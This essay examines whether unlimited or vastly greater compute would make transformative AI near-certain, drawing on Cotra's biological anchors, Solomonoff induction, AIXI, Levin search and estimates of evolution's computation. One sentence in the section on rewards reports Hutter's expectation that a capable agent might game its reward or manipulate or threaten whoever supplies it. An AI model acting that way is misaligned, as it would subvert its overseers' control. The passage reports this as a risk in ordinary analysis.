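# Would unlimited computing power make transformative AI near-certain?

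## What is being supposed, and how it enters a forecast

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that changes the world about as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Forecasters trying to date its arrival sometimes consider a counterfactual in which computing power is free, infinite, or a trillion times more plentiful, but ideas about how to build AI are unchanged. Some think transformative AI would then be almost certain, and conclude that it will also come sooner in the real world, where computing power is limited but growing fast.

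The question separates two possible obstacles to transformative AI, a shortage of computing power and a shortage of ideas, which call for different forecasts. Chip prices and budgets follow trends that a forecaster can measure and extend, so it is possible to estimate roughly when a shortage of computing power will end. There is no such trend for predicting when someone will have a missing idea. In *Forecasting Transformative AI*, Filan (2021) interviewed Ajeya Cotra, then a senior research analyst at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, who said opinion had tended to fall into two groups. Some people noticed that a computer as powerful as the brain was already cheap and expected human-level AI any day. Others thought deep learning, the training of large artificial neural networks, could never produce human-level AI, which they expected in about seventy years. Cotra thought both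 groups were too confident. Asking how much computing power would be enough with present ideas at least gives them a common quantity to debate.

### Units and terms

Compute is the computing power used to train or run AI systems, including the memory and bandwidth needed to use it. It is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as multiplying two numbers. FLOP measure total work, and FLOP per second measure a machine's speed. In training, a computer adjusts a model's internal numbers (its parameters) until the model performs well on data. Training GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI released in 2020, took about 3×10^23 FLOP. A machine running at 10^15 FLOP per second, a common middle estimate for the human brain, would need about ten years to do that much work. It would need about three trillion years to do 10^35 FLOP, the figure at the centre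 of most discussions of the counterfactual.

An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so twelve of them make a factor of a trillion. Strictly, 10^35 FLOP is eleven and a half orders of magnitude more than was used to train GPT-3. It is twelve more than was used to train AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for playing the video game StarCraft II, which took about 10^23 FLOP. The difference of half an order of magnitude doesn't affect the argument.

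"Comparable to the industrial revolution" is too vague to forecast. Cotra told Filan that she takes it to mean economic growth ten times faster than now, with the world economy doubling every two and a half years instead of every twenty-five. This definition concerns only AI's effects, so either a single general program or many narrow ones could meet it. For modelling, she narrows it to one trained model that would cause that acceleration if copied and deployed everywhere. A virtual worker who could do whatever a human can do remotely, as well and as cheaply, would be enough, though perhaps more than is needed. The training requirement is the number of FLOP needed to train such a model using the ideas of a stated year.

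Ideas enter a forecast as algorithmic progress, meaning improvements in method that reduce the compute needed to reach a given performance. Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by the efficiency gained since some base year. Tom Davidson, who extended Cotra's work in a 2023 report for Open Philanthropy, gives an example in which one FLOP used with 2025 methods achieves as much as ten used with 2020 methods.

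This bookkeeping assumes that ideas and compute trade against each other at some finite rate. If an idea is indispensable, no amount of compute can replace it, and the training requirement without it is infinite. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long written about the dangers of AI, objected to Cotra's forecast partly on this ground. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 retrospective on that forecast, illustrates the worry with the aeroplane, which people could build in 1920 but not in 1900. It also reports that no such break has occurred since 2020, and that better methods have behaved like a multiplier on compute. That is decent evidence for a finite exchange rate over the progress AI has made so far. The counterfactual is largely a way of asking the separate question of whether that rate would hold across twelve orders of magnitude of compute with no new ideas at all.

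### Infinite, enormous or free

People who discuss "unlimited compute" often have different suppositions in mind, and slide from one to another without noticing.

The first case is infinite compute, where any procedure that would end after a finite number of steps ends at once, however wasteful it is. A programmer could test every possible program up to some length, or simulate evolution as many times as it took. No new ideas are added, but crude old ones that needed too much computation become usable, and the time allowed no longer matters. The remaining question is whether anyone can write down what to search for, with the data and tests that exist, and recognise it when it turns up.

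A budget of 10^35 FLOP is enormous but far from infinite. At one operation per candidate, it would cover every program of up to about 116 bits, the length of some fourteen characters of text. Simulating the evolution of nervous systems would take roughly 10^41 FLOP, a million times more. The efficiency of a method therefore still matters a great deal at this scale. Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, considers two ways in which a very large training run might still fail. The first is that the model might need to be bigger, or to see more examples, than anyone had estimated. The second is that gradient descent, the standard technique of improving a model by many small corrections, might get stuck in bad solutions whatever the size of the model. Extra compute directly fixes the first problem but not the second. If gradient descent got stuck, researchers would have to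 fall back on a cruder search that needs far more compute, which would be possible with infinite compute but may not be with 10^35 FLOP.

Anyone using the finite version must also say what else stays fixed, and the usual phrase, "2020 ideas", is loose. Cotra lets researchers use whatever techniques they could design in a few years of effort. Davidson, in the Open Philanthropy report, allows roughly two to five years of experimenting with the new quantity of compute. This allowance is sensible, because nobody in 2020 had worked out how to use a trillion times more compute than was available. But it lets in some new ideas, and a longer period lets in more.

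Cotra and Davidson treat data even more generously. Cotra's probabilities assume that researchers have the data and environments they need, where environments are the simulated or real settings in which a system practises and receives feedback. Davidson's model leaves both out. A forecaster who supposes that the world of 2020 had a trillion times more compute, but only the data it actually had, is assuming less favourable conditions and should give a lower probability.

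The speed of the computation also matters. A total of 10^35 FLOP might come from a trillion times as many machines or from machines a trillion times as fast, and these are not equivalent, because some steps in training must wait for earlier ones. Filan asked whether a giant run might take decades even after somebody could pay for it. Cotra thought the delay would probably be modest for training that resembled existing practice. She said that with 100 million examples, it is often most effective to process 100,000 at a time, in 1,000 successive steps. She was less sure about tasks in which a system must act for months before anyone can tell whether it has done well. She notes in her report that for the longest of these tasks, the model would have to run at thousands of steps per second, or training would take too long.

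Another, much weaker supposition is that compute becomes free while the stock of chips, the ideas and the data all stay as they are. Every project could then afford a large training run, but they would all compete for the same machines. At most, the largest run could use all of them. Davidson estimated in 2023 that the share of the world's compute going to the largest run had room to grow by three or four orders of magnitude, and expected that room to shrink to one or two by 2030. He took the largest run to date to be 3×10^24 FLOP, so the full increase possible in 2023 would have brought it to about 10^28, some seven orders of magnitude short of 10^35. Even if we are confident that 10^35 FLOP would be enough, we can therefore infer almost nothing from that about what free chips would do.

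### The 2020 model

Cotra's report brought the finite version into forecasting. Its method treats compute as the main bottleneck, and Epoch AI's *Grokking bioanchors*, a visual summary from 2022, explains why. Training one big model is a brute-force extension of what laboratories already do. Many successful designs had been around for decades and became competitive only when researchers had enough compute to run them. The compute going into AI had also grown about ten-billion-fold since 2010, while the efficiency of algorithms, measured in image recognition, had improved 44-fold since 2012. Compute is also easy to count, which makes it convenient to forecast with but isn't evidence that it is the main bottleneck.

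The model has three parts. The largest by far is a probability distribution over the training requirement with 2020 ideas. Cotra builds it from biological anchors, which are estimates derived from the brain, a human lifetime, the genome and evolution, each weighted by how plausible she finds it. The distribution spans about 22 orders of magnitude. She trims the low end, ruling out anything below AlphaStar's 10^23 FLOP and discounting amounts up to 10^27, because if so little were enough, some company would probably have done it already. She reserves 10% of the probability for the possibility that the requirement exceeds every anchor. She does not estimate by how much, and when calculating dates she assumes that in this case transformative AI does not arrive this century.

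She then projects how much compute a project could afford in each future year by multiplying the FLOP a dollar buys by the dollars someone will spend. According to Epoch AI's summary, she assumes that the price of compute halves about every two and a half years until it has fallen by six orders of magnitude. Spending on the largest run doubles every two years after 2025, up to a ceiling of 1% of the GDP of the largest country. Finally, she projects algorithmic progress, with the compute needed for a given result halving every two to three years, up to a limit that depends on the anchor.

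Put together, these give a short formula. Write F(x) for the probability that x FLOP would be enough with 2020 ideas, C for the compute affordable in some year, and A for the factor by which methods have improved since 2020. The requirement in that year is the 2020 requirement divided by A, so the probability that a project can afford it is

F(C × A).

The product inside the brackets is effective compute. Picture F's underlying distribution as a hill drawn over a line of FLOP amounts, cheap on the left and expensive on the right. Growth in compute moves the forecaster rightward along the line, leaving more and more of the hill behind. New ideas shift the hill itself to the left. A thousandfold gain does the same work either way: if the true requirement is 10^35 FLOP with 2020 ideas, a project can meet it with 10^35 physical FLOP and 2020 methods, or with 10^32 and methods a thousand times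 better. (In the full model the hill also changes shape as it moves, because the limits on algorithmic progress differ between anchors.)

With Cotra's inputs, the formula reaches 50% in 2052, which she rounded to 2050. Her growth rates turned out much too low, especially for algorithmic progress, but this affects C and A, not F. Cotra also pointed out that transformative AI could arrive before the training run is affordable, if several specialised systems together brought about the change, or after, if data or environments were missing.

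The answer to "would 10^35 FLOP be enough?" is the value of F at 10^35 FLOP, which doesn't depend on dates or chip prices. Cotra's distribution puts it near 50%. She gives 35% of the weight to hypotheses with medians of 10^33 FLOP or less, and another 30% to one with a median of about 3×10^34. Nearly all of the 35% and a little over half of the 30% lie below 10^35 FLOP. The small part of the 35% above that level is roughly offset by the part of the remaining hypotheses below it. Davidson's own median, 10^36 FLOP, implies an answer slightly under one half.

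Infinite compute corresponds to the far right of the curve, where Cotra's F has reached 90% and her framework does not cover the remaining 10%. The formula does not work for free compute, because a dollar would buy unlimited FLOP and C would be infinite even though no chips had been added. A forecaster would have to count the machines that exist instead of calculating how much compute people can afford.

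A forecaster who answers 90% at 10^35 FLOP disagrees with Cotra about F more than it first appears. Cotra reserves 10% for requirements beyond every anchor. She puts another 40% on requirements above 10^35 FLOP, most of it below the evolution anchor, at about 10^41. A forecaster who keeps the 10% reserve and still answers 90% leaves no probability for a requirement between 10^35 FLOP and that anchor.

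## What mathematics says about unlimited computation

Mathematicians have studied infinite compute, which Cotra's framework doesn't cover. They have described procedures that would learn to predict or act well in almost any environment, given enough computation. These procedures are the strongest grounds for thinking unlimited computing power would make transformative AI near-certain. The case for them rests largely on theorems, so the doubts are about what the theorems assume and how much computation is "enough".

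### Chess

The mathematician Claude Shannon (1950), in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, described a program that would play perfectly. It considers every legal move, every reply, every reply to that, and so on until each line of play ends in a win, loss or draw. It then works backwards, choosing the best result on its own turns and assuming that the opponent does likewise. Shannon reckoned on about 30 legal moves in a typical position, so roughly 1,000 possibilities for a move and its reply, and 10^120 lines in a game of 40 moves. At one line per microsecond, the machine would need more than 10^90 years to choose its first move. (The arithmetic actually gives about 10^106.)

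If it examined one line per operation, this program could look almost twelve moves ahead with 10^35 operations. Each further move multiplies the work by 1,000, so a trillion times more compute would add four moves.

Better algorithms save far more computation. Shannon put the number of possible positions at roughly 10^43, so a program that remembered each position's value and never analysed it twice would need about 77 orders of magnitude less computation. Shannon instead recommended giving up on perfect play, searching a few moves deep, and scoring the resulting positions by rough rules such as counting the pieces. When IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, 47 years later, programmers had much faster machines and new ideas such as alpha-beta pruning, which skips lines of play that cannot affect the choice of move.

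### Solomonoff induction

A chess programmer knows the rules in advance, but an AI acting in the world has to work them out from experience. In 1964, Ray Solomonoff proposed a completely general way to do this. His method treats experience as a string of 0s and 1s and predicts the next symbol.

1. Take every possible program for some universal computer (one that can run any program), and give each a weight of 2^(−ℓ), where ℓ is its length in bits.
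2. Discard every program whose output contradicts the data so far.
3. Predict with the rest. The probability that the next symbol is 1 is the weight of the surviving programs that print a 1 next, divided by the weight of all the survivors.

Marcus Hutter's *Towards a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence* (2000) defines P(x), in slightly simplified notation, as the sum of 2^(−ℓ(p)) over all programs p whose output begins with x, where ℓ(p) is the length of p in bits. The probability that symbol a follows x is then P(xa)/P(x). The weight 2^(−ℓ(p)) is the chance of producing p by tossing a coin for each of its bits, so short programs count for much more than long ones. Suppose the data are 010101 and only two programs fit them: a 10-bit program that alternates 0 and 1 forever, and a 20-bit program that prints 010101 and then only 1s. The shorter program has 1,024 times the weight, so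 the method gives odds of 1,024 to 1 that the next symbol is 0.

Solomonoff proved that this method predicts well. The proof assumes only that the data come from some computable process, which may be random as long as its probabilities are computable. If the shortest program describing that process has K bits, the total expected squared error over an endless sequence is less than about 0.7K plus a constant. For a process that takes 1,000 bits to describe, that bound is about 700 plus the constant. Because the total is finite, the errors must shrink towards zero, without anyone having to specify what kind of process produced the data.

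But no computer can carry out the method exactly, because some programs run for ever without printing another symbol, and there is no general way to distinguish them from programs that are merely slow. *Solomonoff Induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) shows that no computable method can have the same guarantee, using an argument that goes back to the philosopher Hilary Putnam. For any computable predictor, one can build a sequence by calculating the predictor's forecast at each step and writing down whichever symbol it gives the lower probability. The sequence is computable because the predictor is, but the predictor will never learn it.

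Even the counterfactual's infinite computer therefore could not run exact Solomonoff induction, which does not end after a finite number of steps. Exact induction would need a hypercomputer, which Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment, describes in its entry *Hypercomputer* as an imaginary machine for questions beyond any finite computer, however large. The infinite computer could still run versions with a time limit on each program, set as high as anyone liked.

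### AIXI

Hutter's AIXI extends the method from prediction to action. In each cycle k, an agent takes an action aₖ and receives an observation oₖ and a reward rₖ, a number that measures how well it is doing. This continues until cycle m, the end of its life. The rule for choosing an action, which Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, fits on one line, is

aₖ = arg max(aₖ) Σ(oₖrₖ) … max(aₘ) Σ(oₘrₘ) [rₖ + … + rₘ] Σ(q : U(q, a₁…aₘ) = o₁r₁…oₘrₘ) 2^(−ℓ(q))

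The round brackets after each max and Σ show what it ranges over. The formula is easiest to read from the right.

- The last sum is Solomonoff induction with actions added. Each q is a program that might be the agent's world, and U is the universal computer that runs it. Given the actions, q produces observations and rewards. The sum adds the weights of all the programs that would produce one particular history, made up of what has already happened and one imagined future.
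- The square brackets hold the total reward from now until the end of that imagined future.
- The alternating max and Σ are a search tree like Shannon's. Each Σ averages over what the world might do next, and each max picks the best action given what the agent would have seen by then.
- The arg max at the front returns the action that begins the best plan.

Suppose one cycle is left and two candidate worlds remain possible, with programs of 10 and 12 bits. Their weights are in the ratio 4 to 1, so their probabilities are 80% and 20%. The left lever gives a reward of 1 in the first world and nothing in the second, and the right lever gives nothing in the first and 3 in the second. The expected rewards are 0.8 and 0.6, so AIXI pulls the left lever. With more cycles left, an action that revealed which world was real could be worth taking for the information alone. The formula accounts for this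 without a separate rule for exploration.

*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report that Hutter co-wrote, explains that AIXI is optimal in the sense that no other agent gets more reward on average across all computable environments, if simpler environments count for more. Another agent may do better in a particular environment. The guarantees are also weaker than those for prediction. Hutter found that no simple equivalent of the error bound holds for rewards. One difficulty is that AIXI's predictions provably become accurate only for the history that unfolds, whereas a planner also needs to know what would have followed from actions it never took.

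### Versions that a finite computer could run

In 1973, Leonid Levin published a simpler universal method for problems whose answers are easy to check, such as factoring a large number, where anyone can multiply the proposed factors together. Levin search runs all programs in parallel, gives each program p a fraction 2^(−ℓ(p)) of the computer's time, checks whatever they print, and stops at the first correct answer (Hutter 2002, *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems*). If some program p solves the problem, Levin search takes at most 2^(ℓ(p)) times as long as p takes to run and have its answer checked. Nobody needs to know how to solve the problem, but the search can take very long. If a 50-bit program would need one second, including the check, the bound for Levin search is about 36 million years.

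Hutter also devised an algorithm that is at most about five times slower than the fastest program that provably solves the problem, plus some fixed amounts of extra time. One of those amounts grows exponentially with the length of the proof that the program is correct, so the algorithm moves the exponential term rather than removing it. Hutter warns that the usual notation for "a constant" would hide a factor of 10^42 just as easily as a factor of 5.

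AIXItl is a version of AIXI limited to programs of at most l bits that run for at most t steps per cycle. Each program proposes an action and estimates the reward it will bring. AIXItl first searches through all proofs up to some length and keeps only the programs that provably never overestimate their reward. In each cycle, it runs these programs and takes the action with the highest estimate. There are up to about 2^l programs and each may run for t steps, so a cycle takes on the order of t·2^l steps. The initial proof search takes even more.

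AIXItl is the nearest thing to a proof that enough compute would produce AI. If any program of length l and speed t can do a person's work, AIXItl with those limits should do about as well, and nobody has to know how the program works. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2003) lists some exceptions. A program might act well but be unable to justify its actions with a high rating, or it might never overrate itself but have no proof of this. AIXItl can also switch programs from one cycle to the next, and a program that takes over halfway through another's strategy may handle it badly.

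### What computation does not supply

All these agents need a reward. For chess, the programmer can use wins and losses. For running a company or doing original biology, someone has to turn "doing well" into a number and supply it often enough for the agent to learn, and faster computers do not make this easier. An agent may also raise the number in ways its designers did not intend. Hutter expects that a capable agent might manipulate or threaten whoever hands out the rewards.

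They also need a stream of experience. AIXI learns from about as few observations as any general method could, but it begins with no knowledge of the world at all, and Hutter remarks that a robot with AIXI for a brain would need a teacher at first, or it would run out of battery. Unlimited compute squeezes more out of each observation without adding any observations. (How much finite data limits real systems is a question for experiments.)

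The mathematics also assumes that the agent stands outside its world, and that only actions, observations and rewards pass between them. A real computer is part of the world, and something in the world can switch it off or alter it. AIXI also considers only environments simpler than itself, meaning ones that a computer could at least approximate from below. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) points out that if another AIXI is part of the environment, the true environment is not among those the first one considers, and the guarantees no longer hold. The paper extends the theory to deal with this.

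These gaps seem manageable with infinite compute. A programmer could search for the shortest program that reproduces, within some generous time limit, the enormous amount of text people have written. That program would have to capture most of the regularities in the text, including how experts reason. Hutter set up a prize for compressing Wikipedia for similar reasons. The infinite computer could also find any mathematical proof of reasonable length and the best solution to any design problem that engineers could state exactly. Transformative AI only has to transform the world and need not be a single general agent, so near-certainty seems justified, although no theorem proves that these abilities would transform the world.

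### Does brute force count as intelligence?

Some AI researchers think AIXI has little to do with intelligence, which they take to be the skill of getting good results from limited resources. An agent with unlimited computing power can model everything at the finest level of detail, but a limited one has to decide when to think about atoms, when to think about chairs, and how to keep the two models consistent. On this view, studying the unlimited case leaves out the hard part of the problem and may lead researchers to work on the wrong things.

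Defenders reply that knowing how to solve a problem with unlimited compute is conceptual progress. In an 1836 essay about a supposed chess-playing automaton that had a man hidden inside, Edgar Allan Poe argued that no mere machine could play chess, because each step of a calculation follows inevitably from the one before, while no chess move determines the next. Poe lacked the idea of a search tree, and a faster machine would not have helped him. Claude Shannon had that idea, so he knew what computation would solve chess, even though no computer could finish it. Unbounded analysis follows the same reasoning. It starts by asking what program one would run on an impossibly large computer, on the grounds that anyone who cannot answer cannot solve the problem on a small computer either.

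Hutter makes a similar case for AIXI. Unlimited computation would make perfect chess trivial, but not driving a car or surviving in the wild, because those problems are hard even to state precisely. AIXI is a proposed way to state them. Hutter concedes that it only moves the problem of AI to another level, leaving "(mere) computational questions". Genewein and colleagues compare the theory to thermodynamics, from which an engineer cannot immediately work out how to build a modern engine.

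The defenders seem right about understanding, and with infinite compute the objection hardly matters, because a system that transformed the economy by brute force would still have transformed it. With any finite amount of compute, the critics have the stronger argument, because the outcome then depends on efficiency.

### What a factor of a trillion buys

There are 2^n programs of length n bits, so each extra bit doubles the work of trying them all. Since 2^40 is about 1.1×10^12, a trillion times more compute extends the search by only about 40 bits, or five characters of text. If trying each program took one step, AlphaStar's 10^23 FLOP would cover programs of up to about 76 bits. Adding 40 bits gives the 116 bits mentioned earlier, enough for the Python program print("hello").

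Assuming one step per program is also far too generous, because a program that learns has to do its learning before anyone can judge it. If each candidate needed as much computation as AlphaStar did, 10^35 FLOP would be enough to test a trillion candidates, or every program of up to about 40 bits. A short script for training a neural network might compress to 1,000 characters, or 8,000 bits. There are about 10^2,408 programs of that length, so increasing the budget from 10^23 to 10^35 FLOP would still leave almost all of them untested.

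The length of a program depends on the language it is written in. In a language with a single instruction for "train a large neural network", the script would be very short and the search might find it, but the language's designer would have supplied the crucial idea. The choice of language makes little difference over an endless stream of data, because switching languages changes program lengths by at most a fixed amount. But Sterkenburg stresses that this amount can be as large as one likes for a given piece of data. It could easily take up all 116 bits available to the search.

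Exhaustive search may not be the best possible method. Genewein and colleagues list, among recent products of AI, candidate refutations of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that a logic puzzle called 3-SAT takes exponential time to solve. Searching for a program can be turned into a 3-SAT puzzle, but the usual translation needs variables for every step the program runs, so solving 3-SAT faster would not obviously help to find long-running programs. Hutter expected that removing the factor of 2^l without losing generality would be very difficult.

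By 2011 an approximation of AIXI had learned noughts and crosses, a simplified form of poker and a version of Pac-Man without being told the rules, but it relied on clever shortcuts for both prediction and planning. Genewein and colleagues write that brute-force versions would need compute to grow very rapidly for only linear gains in intelligence, and that adding compute to naive search fails in almost every domain beyond toy problems.

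Training a large model to predict text can be seen as a rough approximation of Solomonoff induction that improves with scale, which lends some support to the idea that present methods could achieve a great deal with more computation. Sterkenburg's analysis gives a reason to doubt how strong that support is. Any computable predictor counts as an approximation of Solomonoff induction under some choice of universal computer and cut-off, so we learn little about a predictor from knowing that it is one. Every such approximation also lacks the guarantee that made Solomonoff induction attractive. There is good evidence that large models improve with scale, but it comes from training them, not from Solomonoff's theorem.

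So the theorems support near-certainty for infinite compute, and almost nothing follows from them about 10^35 FLOP. They are no evidence that 10^35 FLOP is too little, either, because nobody would spend it on trying programs one by one. (Evolution is a less blind search, and its cost needs a separate estimate.)

### Universal approximation

People sometimes make a similar argument from the universal approximation theorems, which mathematicians began proving for neural networks in the late 1980s. In a standard version, a network with a single layer of internal units can match any continuous function, over a bounded range of inputs, as closely as one likes if the layer is wide enough. A good remote worker turns emails, documents and conversations into replies and decisions. If this mapping is a function of the right kind, some network can reproduce it, so a big enough network should be able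 to do the job.

The theorem guarantees that the network exists, but it gives no useful limit on its size. A crude construction divides the range of each input into ten parts and stores one answer for every combination. With 35 inputs it needs 10^35 answers, and a trillion times more compute would allow only twelve more inputs, while a small photograph has thousands. Functions that matter in practice have structure that networks can exploit, so real networks can be far smaller, but the theorem doesn't establish how much smaller.

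The theorem also doesn't show how to find the right parameter values for the network. Genewein and colleagues make their hopeful conjecture conditional on a sufficiently expressive model and a powerful enough optimiser, and universal approximation helps only with the first. With infinite compute, a programmer could meet the second condition by trying every combination of parameter values and keeping the one that best fits the data, though many networks might fit equally well and disagree about new cases. With 10^35 steps, at one step per combination, this search could cover a network of only seven 16-bit parameters. Gradient descent trained the 175 billion parameters of GPT-3 with about three trillionths of that compute, and the universal approximation theorems don't explain why that worked.

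## Evolution and the brain as bounds on the compute needed

Evolution produced human intelligence through a physical process, without a designer or a theory of intelligence. A computer that repeated enough of that process should get a similar result, and human-level intelligence that anyone could copy cheaply would very probably be transformative. This argument gives a useful figure for the compute needed, unlike the theorems about AIXI. Cotra uses the argument to set the highest of her biological anchors.

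### The six anchors

The lifetime anchor is the simplest. A person takes about a billion seconds (32 years) to become fully productive. At 10^15 FLOP per second, a brain does 10^24 FLOP in that time, only ten times as much as AlphaStar's training. Cotra multiplies this by about 1,000, partly because artificial networks need far more experience than people do. GPT-3, for example, trained on about a hundred lifetimes' worth of reading. Babies may also be born with a head start, such as a rough sense of faces or of how objects move. The 10^24 FLOP leave out the computation evolution used to produce that head start, so a lifetime's computation is not an upper bound.

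Three more anchors start from the size of the brain. Cotra supposes that a transformative model would do 10^16 FLOP per second of experience, ten times as much as a brain, because human designs tend to be less efficient than natural ones. With the proportions usual in 2020, such a network would have about 3×10^14 parameters. Extrapolating from smaller networks, it would need roughly 10^13 training examples. The cost of training is then

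FLOP per second × seconds per example × number of examples.

The middle term is the effective horizon, the amount of experience a model needs before it gets a useful signal about how well it is doing. It may be a second for predicting the next word, and months or years for learning to master unfamiliar skills. Cotra calls this her biggest source of uncertainty, and considers short, medium and long horizons, centred on about 32 seconds, 9 hours and a year. For a 32-second horizon, the formula gives about 3×10^30 FLOP. Her full calculation uses probability distributions instead of single values and gives 10^31 FLOP. The full calculation exceeds the simple formula by more at longer horizons.

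The genome anchor uses the same method with far fewer parameters, 7.5×10^8, one for each byte of information in human DNA. It treats evolution as a search among compact genomes that build large brains, not among the brains themselves. Cotra doubts that researchers could quickly find such a compact design. Mice have genomes as long as ours, and by her reckoning a model that has one parameter per byte of the mouse genome and can learn new video games as well as a person should have cost only about $2 million to train in 2020, but nobody had built one.

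| Anchor | Median FLOP | Weight | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human lifetime | 10^28 | 5% | 5% |
| Brain-sized network, short horizon | 10^31 | 20% | 25% |
| Genome | 3×10^33 | 10% | 35% |
| Brain-sized network, medium horizon | 3×10^34 | 30% | 65% |
| Brain-sized network, long horizon | 10^38 | 15% | 80% |
| Evolution | 10^41 | 10% | 90% |
| More than any anchor | not estimated | 10% | 100% |

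The lifetime median was 10^27 before Cotra trimmed the low end. Each weight is her probability that the smallest training run that would work falls in that anchor's range. Only the evolution anchor is based on a process known to have produced general intelligence from scratch. A brain shows how much computation is enough to run a human mind, but not how much it takes to develop one from scratch.

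### Counting evolution's computation

Cotra multiplies three rough numbers.

1. The first animals with neurons lived about 600 million years ago, or 2×10^16 seconds, which she rounds to 10^16. (She also writes "~1 billion years" in one place, which would add less than a factor of two.)
2. For most of that time, the typical animal was tiny. Nematodes, a group of mostly microscopic worms, number between 10^20 and 10^22 today, so she takes 10^21 as the average population.
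3. The best-studied nematode has about 7,500 connections between its neurons. She allows 10^4 FLOP per second for each worm.

The worms together do 10^25 FLOP per second, or 10^41 FLOP over 10^16 seconds. At this rate, AlphaStar's training run equals about a hundredth of a second of evolution, and 10^35 FLOP equals about 300 years.

Some discussions instead put the evolution anchor at 10^45 FLOP, which is not Cotra's estimate. Ahuja and Schmidt (2023), in *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, attribute it to the researcher Ege Erdil, who started from energy instead of neurons. Earth receives about 4×10^24 joules of sunlight a year. Landauer's principle, a physical law, sets the minimum energy needed to erase one bit of information, which is about 3×10^−23 joules at the temperature of deep space. Dividing the first figure by the second gives about 10^47 erasures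 a year. Erdil then reduced this by about eleven orders of magnitude, because one FLOP needs hundreds of erasures, real systems use far more energy than the theoretical minimum, Earth is warmer than space, and most sunlight doesn't contribute to evolution. That leaves 10^36 FLOP a year, or 10^45 over a billion years.

The 10^41 figure is an estimate of the computation that nervous systems performed, while 10^45 is a generous allowance for all the information processing that evolution could have involved. A simulation of evolution could need more than 10^45, because simulating a physical process can take much more computation than the process itself performs.

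Ahuja and Schmidt redid the energy calculation using the efficiency of real brains and bodies, and got 6×10^40 and 2×10^40 FLOP, close to Cotra's figure. This only mildly supports that figure, because the answer depends heavily on how much of the energy is attributed to nervous systems. At a brain's efficiency of about 5×10^13 FLOP per joule, a thousandth of Earth's energy over a billion years would be enough for about 10^44 FLOP.

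### Worms and their surroundings

Nearly all of the 10^41 FLOP is the activity of worms, or of animals about as simple. The people alive today do almost as much computation per second as the nematodes, but there have been large numbers of people for only a moment of evolutionary time. Roughly 100 billion people have ever lived. If all of them had reached the age of 32, their brains would have done 10^35 FLOP between them, a millionth of the anchor. (It doesn't follow that 10^35 FLOP would be enough to produce intelligence, because every one of those brains began with the results of earlier evolution.)

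Most of the worms were not our ancestors, so a simulation could presumably leave out many of them, which suggests that 10^41 is too high. But nobody knows how many it could leave out, and large populations help natural selection pick out small advantages. Counting only neurons may also understate what such simple animals do. Cotra mentions that simulating an early animal's DNA might take more computation than simulating its nervous system. Partly for that reason, she doesn't lower the anchor, even though she sees ways to improve on evolution.

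A more serious omission is the environment the animals lived in. The forecaster Nuño Sempere objected that computing what a neuron does requires also computing what the animal senses. A program that learns Go needs a simulated board as well as a simulated player, and for evolution the equivalent of the board was the Earth. Ahuja and Schmidt estimated that running Minecraft for a billion years would take about 5×10^27 FLOP, and that running an existing simulation of the atmosphere would take 4×10^29. Both are negligible beside 10^41 FLOP, but a single game of Minecraft is too small to hold 10^21 worms.

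Defenders of the anchor have offered a more demanding calculation. If the environment gets 4×10^24 FLOP per second, less than half as much as the brains, then each 10-by-10-metre square of the Earth's surface gets nearly 10^12 FLOP per second, about the power of a decent graphics card. That seems like plenty for large animals, but dividing the total among the worms leaves each one 4,000 FLOP per second for everything it touches, smells and eats. Giving every worm 10^11 FLOP per second would raise the total to 10^48 FLOP. At the extreme, a blogger known as Meandering Moose proposed simulating life and its surroundings molecule by molecule, which would take 10^60 FLOP even at one operation per atom per second, and that rate is probably far too low.

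Molecular detail is surely unnecessary, but nobody knows how simple a simulated world could be and still let intelligence evolve. Ahuja and Schmidt spent about fifteen hours on the question and made little progress. A designer might use environments that take much less compute to simulate, such as text, mathematics or games against copies of the same system, and this may well work. But each such simplification replaces something that happened in evolution with a guess about what mattered, which makes evolution weaker evidence that the simulation would produce intelligence.

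The same problem affects the simulated brains. In a review that Ahuja and Schmidt summarise, Jennifer Lin argues that evolution searched a much larger space of designs than 2020 algorithms cover, and that researchers don't know how to describe that space. Brains have complicated feedback connections, and their wiring changes during life. A researcher with 10^41 FLOP would still have to decide which kinds of brain the simulation could produce.

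### One success in one attempt

Observers can only find themselves on a planet where evolution produced observers. They see one attempt and one success whether intelligence arises on half of all suitable planets or on one in 10^20. *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, a 2012 paper by Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom, examines this problem. If our ancestors were extremely lucky, a single rerun of evolution would probably fail, and 10^41 FLOP would be far too little.

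Ahuja and Schmidt describe Erdil's estimate of how much the evolution-based compute figure should be raised. He used a model by the economist Robin Hanson, in which life has to pass about six very improbable steps and an expanding civilisation arises on roughly one planet in 10^20. Simulating 10^20 planets would add 20 orders of magnitude to the compute needed. But one long run is far more useful than many short ones, because it keeps the steps already passed. With six improbable steps, the chance of completing them all rises with roughly the sixth power of the run's length, so a run about 2,000 times longer would make success 10^20 times likelier. With three steps, the run would have to be about 5 million times longer. Erdil concluded that the correction was probably at most six orders of magnitude.

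He also suggested that it might be zero. Hanson's model spaces the improbable steps evenly, which puts the last one about 300 million years ago. The abilities that distinguish human intelligence appeared within the last 10 million years, so on this view they were not an improbable step. Even so, a simulation that started with the first neurons, 600 million years ago, would still have to get past the step that came 300 million years later, unless its designers knew how to skip it.

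Other animals provide some evidence that intelligence did not evolve by luck alone. Crows and octopuses solve problems well, and their lineages split from ours long before any of the three became intelligent. Humans could have existed even if these animals had never become intelligent. Their abilities show that evolution can reach that level repeatedly, but not that getting from there to human intelligence is easy.

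With infinite compute, none of this matters much, because a programmer could repeat the simulation until it worked.

### Doing better than evolution

But there are also good reasons to expect people to need less computation than evolution did. Natural selection wasn't directed at producing intelligence. Cotra points out that food and living space determined the size of animal populations, which were probably much larger than an efficient search would need. Whether an animal reproduced also depended heavily on luck, so reproduction was a very noisy signal of which brains were better. A designer could test directly for the abilities that mattered.

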